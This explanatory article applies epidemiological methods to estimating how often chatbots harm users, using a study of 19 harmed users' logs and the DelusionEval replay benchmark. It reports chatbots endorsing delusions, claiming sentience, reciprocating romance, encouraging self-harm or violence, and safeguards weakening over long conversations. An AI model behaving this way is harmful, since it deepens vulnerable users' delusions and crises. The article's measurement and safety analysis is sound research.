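# Estimating how often rare harms occur in chatbot conversations when the evidence comes from unrepresentative users

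## What a rate of harm is and how a selected sample distorts it

In 2024 and 2025, newspapers and lawsuits began to describe users who suffered serious psychological harm during long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some became convinced of things that were not true. Others were in a suicidal crisis, and the chatbot handled it badly or encouraged them. Epidemiology, the branch of medicine that measures how often illness occurs in a population, deals with the question of how common such cases are among all chatbot users.

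Two sources give very different figures that are compatible because they cover different groups of users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, and found delusional thinking in all 19. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Moore and colleagues recruited people who already reported harm and set aside logs without signs of delusion, so their 100% follows from how they selected participants and logs. OpenAI started from all active users, but it counted signs in text, which may or may not accompany harm.

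### Four things that pass for harm

Three harms are at issue: delusions that a chatbot starts or strengthens, suicidal crises that it mishandles, and dependence on it at the expense of the rest of a person's life. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is the wider condition in which delusions occur alongside symptoms such as hallucinations and disordered thought. The popular phrase "AI psychosis" is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that AI causes psychosis, as the shorter phrase implies.

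Signs of distress, bad replies, harmful outcomes and outcomes caused by the chatbot each have their own rate. Suppose a user types that the neighbours are poisoning the water, which is a sign of distress. If the chatbot agrees and suggests ways to gather proof, it has given a bad reply. If the user stops sleeping, confronts the neighbours and ends up in hospital, the outcome is harmful. The chatbot caused that outcome if the user would have stayed out of hospital without the chatbot. These rates can easily differ, because a frightened user may get a good reply and still end up in hospital, and a novelist trying out a plot may get a bad reply without being in distress.

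Some researchers distinguish harm or distress in users from failures in a chatbot's responses. OpenAI reports how many users show signs of distress separately from how often its models respond badly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), which covers 119 articles, classifies safety failures in a chatbot's output separately from psychiatric harm to the user, and treats the failures as something that may enable the harm.

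Signs of harm are also less closely tied to outcomes than one might guess. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) notes that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. Psychiatrists sometimes find that their highest-risk patients are the ones who say least. A count of alarming messages could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people who come to harm.

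Estimating how many outcomes a chatbot caused requires the background rate, which is how often the outcome would occur in the same people without the chatbot. Suppose 40 in every 100,000 users develop psychosis in a year, and 35 of them would have done so anyway. The chatbot then accounts for 5 cases (net of any it prevented), and a headline figure of 40 overstates its effect eightfold. Au Yeung and colleagues raise a similar problem with OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. That is roughly 560,000 of a reported 800 million weekly users, but the figure does not separate delusions associated with AI from psychosis in general.

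### What goes into a rate

A rate needs a target population, meaning the people or periods of use it describes. Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues (2026), in the methods tutorial *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, say this population should be defined by person, place and time. "Adults in the United States who sent ChatGPT at least one message in October 2025" meets this standard, but "chatbot users" doesn't because it gives no place or time.

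A rate of harm also needs a unit of analysis, the thing being counted. For chatbots, this could be a message, a conversation, a user in one week (a user-week) or a person. The choice changes the rate a good deal. OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users corresponds to only 0.01% of messages for the same signs, because a user who shows them once also sends plenty of messages about other things. Morrin and colleagues argue that safety tests should use the whole dialogue as their unit, since risk often builds up across many turns that each look harmless.

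Prevalence is the share of units that show the harm in a stated period. Incidence is the number of new cases per unit of time among people at risk. The two can differ greatly because prevalence also depends on how long cases last. In a hypothetical population, 10 in every 100,000 users enter a suicidal crisis each week and another 10 become dependent on a chatbot. If a crisis lasts one week and dependence lasts 26, about 10 users per 100,000 are in crisis at any given moment and about 260 are dependent, although both harms begin equally often. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Epidemiology in Global Health* warns for this reason that prevalence over-represents chronic cases. Deaths add to this bias because people who have died are missing from any later survey.

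Before anyone can count a case, it has to be identified and recorded, which epidemiologists call ascertainment. Doctors, relatives, journalists, support groups and software that scans conversations can all identify cases, but each picks up different things. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

With rare harms specificity matters far more than people tend to expect. Take a condition that affects one person in 10,000, and a detector with sensitivity and specificity both at 99%. Among a million people there are 100 true cases, of which the detector flags 99. There are also 999,900 people without the condition, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,999. The flagged share is then about 1.01% when the truth is 0.01%, and roughly one flag in a hundred is right. (OpenAI makes the same point about rare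 medical conditions in a footnote to its estimates.)

If one knows the two error rates, one can undo the damage. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, quotes the standard correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the correction gives a true rate of 0.01%. If the specificity is really 99.1% rather than 99.0%, the same flagged share implies a true rate of about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Hardly anyone can measure the specificity of a detector for delusions to a tenth of a percentage point, so this kind of correction is unreliable when the harm is rare.

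### Why "most harmed users saw this" is not "most who saw this were harmed"

In 18 of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The logs came from harmed users, so this figure (about 95%) is the share of harmed users in the sample whose chatbot talked this way. The risk to a user whose chatbot talks this way is a different quantity, the share of all such users who come to harm. Estimating it requires knowing how many unharmed users also had such a chatbot, and a sample of harmed users doesn't include them.

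A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on the missing information. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users suffer harm, and 95 of those 100 used a chatbot that claimed to be sentient.

| Share of unharmed users who meet the feature | Unharmed users who meet it | Harmed users who meet it | Share harmed among all who meet it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 20% | 19,980 | 95 | 0.47% |
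| 95% | 94,905 | 95 | 0.1% |

In the top row the feature is a serious warning sign, but in the bottom row it carries no information, since users who encounter it come to harm exactly as often as everybody else. The harmed users' logs look identical in all three rows. A related mistake in medical testing is to confuse the share of infected people who test negative with the share of negative results that are wrong. Stoye describes this as a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a condition was to begin with. Moore and colleagues warn that several of the behaviours they catalogue also occur in conversations without any delusion, and they do not offer their list as a way to tell delusional logs from others.

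### The selection formula

Most samples include both harmed and unharmed people. A survey that invites "people with experiences of AI chatbots", for example, will usually draw the two groups at different rates. Selection bias is the error that arises when a person's chance of entering a sample depends on what the study is trying to measure.

Its size is easy to work out. Let p be the true share of harmed users in a population of N. Let s1 be the chance that a harmed user enters the sample and s0 the chance that an unharmed user does. On average p·s1·N harmed users and (1 − p)·s0·N unharmed users end up in the sample. Divide the harmed by the total, and N cancels:

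sample rate = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by s0 shows that s1 and s0 matter only through their ratio, s1/s0. This selection ratio, r, is how many times as likely a harmed user is to enter the sample as an unharmed one.

sample rate = p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2021), in *A statistical model of COVID-19 testing in populations*, arrive at the same expression for epidemics, where people with symptoms are more likely to get tested. They write the selection ratio as e^b and call b the testing bias.

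Suppose there are a million users, the true rate of harm is 0.1% and the selection ratio is 100. If one in ten of the 1,000 harmed users enters the sample, and one in a thousand of the 999,000 unharmed users does, the sample contains 100 harmed users and 999 unharmed ones. The rate of harm among these 1,099 people is 9.1%, or about one in eleven, compared with one in a thousand among all users.

The ratio of 100 is hypothetical. Böttcher and colleagues regard values of b around 1 as realistic for COVID-19 testing, which would put the ratio nearer 3. But large ratios can easily arise, because selection happens in stages and the ratios from each stage multiply. *Studies of prevalence* (Buitrago-Garcia, Salanti and Low, 2022) distinguishes the invitation to a study from the decision to take part, and a study of chat logs adds a third stage when researchers decide which logs to keep. If harmed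 users are five times as likely to see the call for volunteers, five times as likely to answer it and four times as likely to have their logs accepted, the overall ratio is 100.

Could one start from the 9.1% and work back to the truth? Not without knowing r. All of these pairs give the same sample rate:

| True rate | Selection ratio that yields a sample rate of about 9.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 10,000 |
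| 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 9.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.1 |

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way makes the 9.1% estimate more precise, but it doesn't help us tell which row is correct.

Stoye works out what a sample can show about the true rate without any assumption about who enters it. The confirmed cases set a lower bound, but the upper bound is 100%, since everyone outside the sample might be a case. Nineteen confirmed cases in a population of 800 million would put the rate between 1 in 42 million and 100%. If we make the modest assumption that harmed people are at least as likely as others to enter the sample, the sample rate becomes the upper bound. For the invented survey, the true rate is then at most 9.1%. If a sample contains only harmed people, the upper bound is still 100%.

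Even the modest assumption is probably safe in many cases. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes people who refer themselves to a study because they know they had the exposure and suspect they have the outcome. Volunteers for a study of chatbot harm fit that description fairly well. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues cite a systematic review of chlamydia surveys in which the surveys with the lowest response found the most infection, which suggests that people at high risk were the most eager to take part.

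But selection can also leave harmed people underrepresented. *How many people are infected?* (2020) finds some indication that people who came forward for Austria's mass COVID-19 testing were less likely to carry the virus than those who stayed away. Stigma can have this effect, and chatbot harms carry plenty of it. With delusions, a person who still believes what the chatbot confirmed sees no harm to report. People who have died, or who are too ill to fill in a form, can't volunteer either. The selection ratio may well be lower for the gravest outcomes than for milder ones, and it isn't obvious that it always stays above 1.

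Statistical weighting, the usual correction for an unrepresentative survey, does little when people volunteer because they were harmed. If a sample has too many young men, analysts can count each of them for less until the sample matches the census. Baumeister and colleagues note that this works when the sample is as good as random among people who share the measured characteristics. But if harm leads people to volunteer, a 40-year-old woman who was harmed is more likely to be in the sample than one who wasn't, and weighting by age and sex can't correct for that.

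Information from outside the sample would settle the matter. Böttcher and colleagues estimate the bias in official COVID-19 figures by comparing them with a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Once the random sample supplies p, we can calculate the selection ratio from the formula.

### Small counts

Random samples have their own difficulty with rare harms, which is that they contain very few cases. If each of n users independently has a small chance p of being a case, the number of cases follows very nearly a Poisson distribution with mean m = n·p. The probability of seeing exactly k cases is then

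e^(−m) · m^k / k!

If the true rate is 0.1%, researchers who examine 5,000 randomly chosen users should expect 5 cases. By luck alone, they have about a 12% chance of finding two or fewer and about a 7% chance of finding nine or more, so two equally careful teams could publish rates that differ by a factor of three or four.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a small count, the usual estimate plus or minus a margin works badly because the distribution is lopsided. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a teaching handout, instead calculates the limits directly from the Poisson distribution. The lower limit is the mean at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability. The upper limit is the mean at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% probability. For 5 cases, the 95% limits are 1.62 and 11.67.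 Among 5,000 users, that is a rate between 0.03% and 0.23%, a sevenfold range. For 30 cases, the limits are 20.24 and 42.83, about a twofold range.

This kind of error remains even with full access to the data. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes in its standards for mortality statistics that even a complete count of deaths is one of many results the same circumstances could have produced, and that the random variation tends to be relatively large when there are fewer than about 100 deaths. A company that scanned every conversation on its service would face the same problem when counting its rarest outcomes.

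When a sample of n users contains no cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate near 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This limit is one-sided; an interval that leaves 2.5% at each end has an upper limit of 3.69/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A reviewer who reads the histories of 300 random users and finds no delusional spiral has shown only that the rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.07% would take about 4,300 users with no cases.

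Drug regulators use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance for side effects that never appeared in trials and surfaced only in later reports from doctors and patients. The guidance is to estimate their frequency from the trials with the rule of three, not from the number of reports. The selection ratio for such reports is unknown.

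These intervals account only for chance error. They assume that users are drawn at random, that they are independent and that the detector makes no mistakes. Independence fails if one counts messages instead of users, because messages from the same user resemble each other. Because detection can be imperfect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* considers how thoroughly the researchers looked in any study that found no harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the researchers would have detected only half of the true cases, the upper limit after finding none is about 6/n instead of 3/n.

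Selection can bias an estimate by far more than its confidence interval suggests. Suppose 10,000 people volunteer for a study, the true rate of harm is 0.1%, and harmed users are 100 times as likely as others to volunteer (a selection ratio of 100). About 910 of the volunteers will be cases, and the standard 95% interval will run from roughly 8.5% to 9.7%. The interval is narrow and correctly calculated, but the true rate is about ninety times lower. Selection can also make harm look rarer than it is. If harmed users are one-tenth as likely as others to take part, finding no cases among 3,000 participants is compatible with a true rate of 1%, even though the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.1%.

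## Nineteen chat logs from people who said they were harmed

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed in March 2026 are the most detailed record so far of how delusional spirals unfold. These are long conversations in which a user's delusions and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. We can learn almost nothing from the logs about how many users have such conversations.

### How the logs came in

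From September 2025 to January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran an online survey to recruit volunteers for research on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Volunteers could upload their chat histories. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI harmed them emotionally. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases also referred participants.

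The team then dropped eight logs that weren't in English, files that were hard to parse, and logs that showed no sign of delusion, which left nineteen participants. Moore and colleagues don't report how many logs they dropped for the last reason, so readers can't calculate what share of the people who came forward had delusional conversations. Only four participants gave demographic details (three men and one woman, aged 30 to 55). Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

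The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median log has about 12,000 messages, and the longest has 121,415 over 583 days, or roughly 208 a day, counting messages from both the user and the chatbot.

### What the messages contained

That is too much text to annotate by hand, so the researchers wrote 28 codes, each defining something a message might do, such as express romantic interest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each code fitted every message on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of seven or higher counted as a match for most codes, but the cutoff was nine for self-harm and violence.

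On average across participants, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Nine logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. One user decided to notify space agencies about a way of seeing into the future. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

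How far can one trust the model's coding? Human raters checked 560 messages, and the model agreed with their majority on 77.9%. Some of that agreement is luck: two raters who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree about 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

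The model's agreement with the human raters here is 0.566. The raters' agreement with one another, on a similar scale, was 0.613, so the model did nearly as well as a person would. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the concepts are hard to apply consistently.

The model's raw counts may be about twice what people would report, which kappa doesn't show. Among the 280 of the 560 messages that were drawn at random, the model found the code in question 49 times and the human majority found it 25 times. The difference varies a lot by code. Human raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the model had flagged as a chatbot claiming sentience, but only 8 of the 12 it had flagged as delusional thinking by a user. The 21.2% figure for sentience claims is therefore more reliable than the 15.5% figure for delusional thinking, although the check on each code used only 20 messages.

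False alarms also affect counts of users. Moore and colleagues write in one place that all 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. According to their appendix table, the lower number counts participants with at least five messages flagged for it. The 19 presumably includes anyone with a single flagged message, which is weak evidence when a model has scanned thousands. If the model wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 messages, a user who wrote 10,000 would have about ten false flags, enough to meet even the five-message threshold.

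Two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged in the most serious categories. They confirmed that 69 of 81 messages expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and that 82 of 133 expressed violent thoughts towards others. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed (people often use euphemisms for suicide), so the true numbers may be higher.

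Within three messages of a suicidal one, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven of the 69, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After violent messages it encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. (One sentence in the paper puts encouragement at 17%, but the figure beside it and the Moore and colleagues project summary both give a third.)

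These reply rates are uncertain because people hand-checked only what users wrote, and the model alone coded the replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed three of ten flags for a chatbot facilitating self-harm and three of ten for facilitating violence. Flags that closely follow a real suicidal message are probably right more often than that, but the true number of cases could still be lower than seven. The messages also came from few people. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones.

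### Findings that the entry rule built in

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way. Everyone in this sample reported harm, so differences among them can't explain why some users are harmed and others aren't.

The problem also affects features that accompany the outcome. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient, but this does not show that the belief drives delusional spirals. Logs had to show signs of delusion to be included, and the researchers' list of delusional codes includes users attributing feelings to the chatbot and chatbots claiming to have them. A log could therefore have been included because it had the feature later found in every case. Suppose 100 harmed people offer their logs and researchers keep only those with a given feature. Every log they keep will have it, whether 60 of the original 100 did or only five.

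Moore and colleagues also used these logs to choose their codes. They developed the codes while reading the logs, started with 53, and kept 28, partly because of how often they occurred there. Behaviours chosen partly for being common in these logs will naturally have high percentages in the same logs.

Linking a feature of chat logs to harm requires a comparison with unharmed users who talk to chatbots about as much as the harmed users do. Suppose a chatbot claims to be sentient in one message out of 1,000, regardless of the user, and these claims harm nobody. A user who receives 100 messages has about a 10% chance of seeing such a claim. The 19 participants received about 11,000 messages each on average, and a user who receives that many is almost certain to see one. Comparing the participants with typical users would therefore make claims of sentience look like a strong risk factor, even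 though the difference came only from heavier use. A better comparison group would have sent similar numbers of messages to the same models in the same months. Case–control studies in medicine use this kind of matching.

However, matching on volume could hide some of the harm that romance causes. In the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message with romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. If romance keeps people talking, and long use harms them, comparing only users with equal volumes leaves out this part of romance's effect. Researchers would need to run the comparison both with and without the matching.

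### How much 391,562 messages weigh

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on the logs for the magazine Futurism in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The study covers a huge number of messages, but they all come from conversations with 19 people, and messages from the same person resemble each other. For example, someone who believes in a new physics one day will probably still be writing about it the next.

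The design effect measures what this resemblance costs. Suppose a code applies to messages with variance σ², and any two messages from the same user have correlation ρ. The sum of m messages from one user then has m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that user's average:

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the messages were independent, the variance of the mean of m messages would be σ²/m. Correlation between messages multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the number of independent messages that would give an equally precise estimate.

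The 19 users' logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per user. If we assume a weak correlation between messages in the same user's logs, ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 1,031, and the logs provide about as much information as 380 independent messages. If ρ were 0.2, that effective number would be 95. More messages from the same users would hardly help, because as the number per user, m, grows, the effective number approaches the number of users divided by ρ, and 19/0.05 is already 380.

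This calculation assumes that all logs are equally long, but the longest contains 31% of the messages and the two longest contain 48%. The five shortest, each a single conversation, together contain less than 1%. For a share computed over all messages together, the standard adjustment replaces m with the sum of the squared log lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which is about 60,400. This raises the design effect to about 3,021 and lowers the effective number to about 130.

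Because the logs differ in length, the estimate can also depend on whether one pools all the messages and takes the share that matches a code, or computes that share for each participant and averages the 19 results. Moore and colleagues' headline percentages are averages across participants. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a companion analysis of the same logs by Ashish Mehta, Jared Moore and colleagues, reports the message totals needed to calculate the pooled shares.

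| What the message does | Pooled share | Average across participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 28.6% | 29.4% |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| User expresses romantic interest | 13.6% | 5.8% |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 21.5% | 9.1% |

The pooled share of romantic messages is the chance that a message drawn at random from all the logs is romantic. The average across participants is the chance if one first picks a participant at random and then one of that person's messages. For romance, the pooled share is more than double the average, because the romantic messages are concentrated in the longer logs. For delusional thinking, the two figures are nearly the same. The average is usually the better summary when the question is about people, although it gives a log of 125 messages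 the same weight as one of 121,415.

Moore and colleagues handle clustering sensibly. They treat the participant as the unit when calculating confidence intervals for the main categories, and their analysis of conversation length allows for correlation between messages from the same person. Like any confidence intervals, theirs don't account for selection bias.

### What the logs do establish

A single well-documented case refutes the claim that chatbots never respond like this, and here there are 19. Journalists confirmed the real events behind some of the logs. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral (*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, 2026). Moore and colleagues report that many of their participants took part in those interviews and that the accounts match the logs.

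The logs also record what each side wrote, which is better evidence than anyone's memory of it. They show chatbots comparing users to Einstein, explaining away counterevidence and returning declarations of love. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. These findings don't depend on how common such users are.

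It is harder to establish whether chatbots cause the spirals. Moore told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* supports a version of this for the 19 logs. Its statistical model fits much better when delusional messages from the chatbot can influence the user, as well as the user's influencing the chatbot. That is decent evidence of a feedback loop within these conversations, but it doesn't show whether the users would have become delusional without a chatbot, or whether a similar loop occurs in conversations that end harmlessly.

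The logs are probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. Romantic messages and claims of sentience occur much more often in longer conversations. These messages may keep people talking, or long conversations may weaken whatever usually stops a chatbot from producing them. Researchers can test the second explanation by experiment, without knowing anything about the wider population of users.

### Replaying the conversations to other models

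In *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues turned transcripts from 18 of the users into a test for other chatbots. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 distinct ones. At each user message in a window, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply shows the behaviour in question, such as endorsing a delusion. At the next user message, the tested model again receives the original transcript, which contains the original chatbot's replies rather than its own.

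The table gives the share of replies showing each behaviour for the original chatbots and four of the 16 models tested.

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again | Grok 4.20 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 62.3% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| Claims or implies sentience | 81.1% | 45.4% | 66.2% | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 90.8% | 50.0% | 71.9% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
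| Facilitates self-harm | 7.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% | 37.4% | 47.4% | 70.0% |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but this isn't evidence of general progress, because the rate also fell for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies. When GPT-4o ran again on the same histories, its rate dropped from 85.4% to 36.7%. The researchers had picked windows in which the behaviour was frequent and confirmed by hand that it was there. If a chatbot gives a bad reply half the time at random, and one keeps only the moments when it did, the rate will be 100% in the record but about 50% on a second attempt. This effect is called regression to the mean. Moore, Mock and colleagues expected a gap for this reason, and add that the original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories of earlier conversations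 that the test lacks.

The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a better baseline than the transcripts. GPT-5.4 is a large improvement on that baseline. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.8%) endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o did, while the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%) endorsed them less often. The test used data from only 18 users, so one unusual person could drive such differences. To check for this, the researchers repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out one participant each time, and the direction of the differences never changed.

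The researchers also tested whether long conversations weaken safeguards by giving GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation before each window. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because they set the amount of context themselves, this is much stronger evidence of an effect than the correlation in the logs. The effect may be larger or smaller in other people's conversations.

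None of these percentages is a rate of failure in ordinary use. They are conditional on histories that had already gone wrong, and Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) accompanies release notes that call the collection "Not a population-representative dataset". To get from the test to an overall rate, one would need

overall rate = h × f1 + (1 − h) × f0

where h is the share of all replies that come after a history like these, f1 is the failure rate on such histories and f0 is the failure rate on all others. DelusionEval estimates only f1. Take GPT-4o's 36.7% for endorsing delusions. If h is one in 10,000, these histories contribute about 4 bad replies per 100,000. If h is one in 100, they contribute 367. The second term could easily be the larger one: with h at one in 10,000, a failure rate of just one in 10,000 on ordinary histories would add another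 10 per 100,000.

The value of h also depends on the model. In the test, each model continues a conversation that another chatbot, usually GPT-4o, helped to steer. If a model had questioned the user's theory at the tenth message, the conversation might never have reached the two-hundredth. A model that scores well on these histories could still harm its own users in ways that don't appear in the 18 transcripts.

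## How medicine got from a few patients to a rate

Two drug-safety investigations began with a few striking cases, much as the study of chatbot harm has, and ended with usable rates. Both took years and needed data that doctors couldn't get from the patients whose cases first raised concern.

### Eight cancers and thirty-two controls

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to the early 1970s to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated several young women for a vaginal cancer called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient told a doctor that her mother had taken DES, which led the other doctors to ask their own patients about it.

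In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of comparable people who don't (the controls). They matched each of eight patients with four women born at the same hospital within five days of the patient, according to *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Arizona State University's summary of their paper. They then interviewed the mothers of both groups about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. The nineteen chat logs have no such comparison group.

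| | Mother took DES | Mother did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daughter had the cancer | 7 | 1 |
| Daughter did not | 0 | 32 |

The odds ratio is the odds of exposure among cases divided by the odds among controls. Here that is (7/1) / (0/32), or (7 × 32) / (1 × 0), which has no finite value. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every cell, which gives (7.5 × 32.5) / (1.5 × 0.5) = 325. This estimate is unreliable, because adding 0.1 instead would give about 2,070.

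A lower limit is more informative. In seven of the eight matched groups, exactly one of the five mothers had taken DES, and each time it was the patient's mother. If DES made no difference, the probability of this would be 1/5 in any one group and 1 in 78,125 in all seven. If the odds ratio is ψ, the probability for one group is ψ/(ψ + 4). The probability for all seven is 2.5% when ψ is about 5.8, so the 95% interval runs from 5.8 to infinity. The study therefore showed a strong association but set no upper limit on its strength.

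One reason for doubt was that the hypothesis came from some of the same patients used to test it. A second study avoided this by using five cases from the New York State Cancer Registry and eight controls. IARC's *Diethylstilbestrol* (2012), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, reports that all five cases and none of the controls had been exposed to synthetic oestrogens before birth. If exposure were unrelated to the cancer, the chance of that split would be 1 in 1,287, ignoring the matching of controls to cases.

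The other doubt was that the pregnancy problems that led doctors to prescribe DES, rather than the drug, might have caused the cancer. Herbst's team did find that the cancer was associated with bleeding and earlier miscarriages, though less strongly than with DES. A later study of registry cases found no link between the cancer and bleeding in pregnancy, which IARC takes as evidence against this explanation.

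### Why the odds ratio survives selection and the rate does not

Suppose that in a whole population A exposed people have a disease and B exposed people don't, while C unexposed people have it and D don't. The relative risk, which is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, is

[A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

If the disease is rare, A is much smaller than B, and C is much smaller than D. The relative risk is then very nearly (A/B) / (C/D), which equals the odds ratio, AD/BC. With risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the relative risk is 10 and the odds ratio is 10.01, but with risks of 50% and 5%, the relative risk is still 10 and the odds ratio is 19.

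Suppose researchers recruit a share f of all cases and a share g of everybody else. The odds ratio in their sample is (fA × gD) / (gB × fC), and both f and g cancel. The ratio f/g is the selection ratio. Harmed people can therefore be a million times more likely than others to enter the study without changing the odds ratio.

This only works if exposure doesn't affect who enters the study. If exposed cases are k times as likely as unexposed cases to take part, the odds ratio will be k times too high. A call for people harmed by chatbots can't meet this condition, because people who became delusional without a chatbot have no reason to answer it.

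Even when the condition holds, a case-control study alone can't measure the absolute risk. One in five women in Herbst's study had the cancer because the researchers chose four controls for each case. All seven exposed daughters in the study had the cancer, but that doesn't mean DES always causes it. Calculating the risk required knowing how many exposed daughters stayed well.

*Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (Heinonen, 1973) estimated how many girls had been exposed to the drug before birth. Records of some 51,000 pregnancies at 12 hospitals showed exposure rates of 1.5% at one Boston hospital and 0.8% at one in Buffalo. IARC gives the rate for the other ten as 0.06%. Heinonen also used market research data on sales to calculate that at most 50,000 girls born in the United States each year from 1960 to 1970 had been exposed. Meanwhile, an international registry collected cases of the cancer.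 Dividing cases by exposed births gives the risk. For example, 50 cases among 50,000 exposed girls born in one year would mean a risk of 1 in 1,000. This method would underestimate the risk, because 50,000 is a maximum and any cases that never reached the registry would be left out.

Researchers could check the answer by following women with documented exposure. According to IARC, the US National Cancer Institute's combined cohort gave a cumulative risk of 1.6 per 1,000 by age 39. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a later count from the same cohort of four cases among 4,822 exposed women, against 0.15 expected. That is about 1 in 1,200, with 95% limits of roughly 1 in 4,400 and 1 in 470, so "about 1 in 1,000" is a fair but loose summary. Although the absolute risk was small, the cancer was around 39 times as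 common among exposed women as in the general population.

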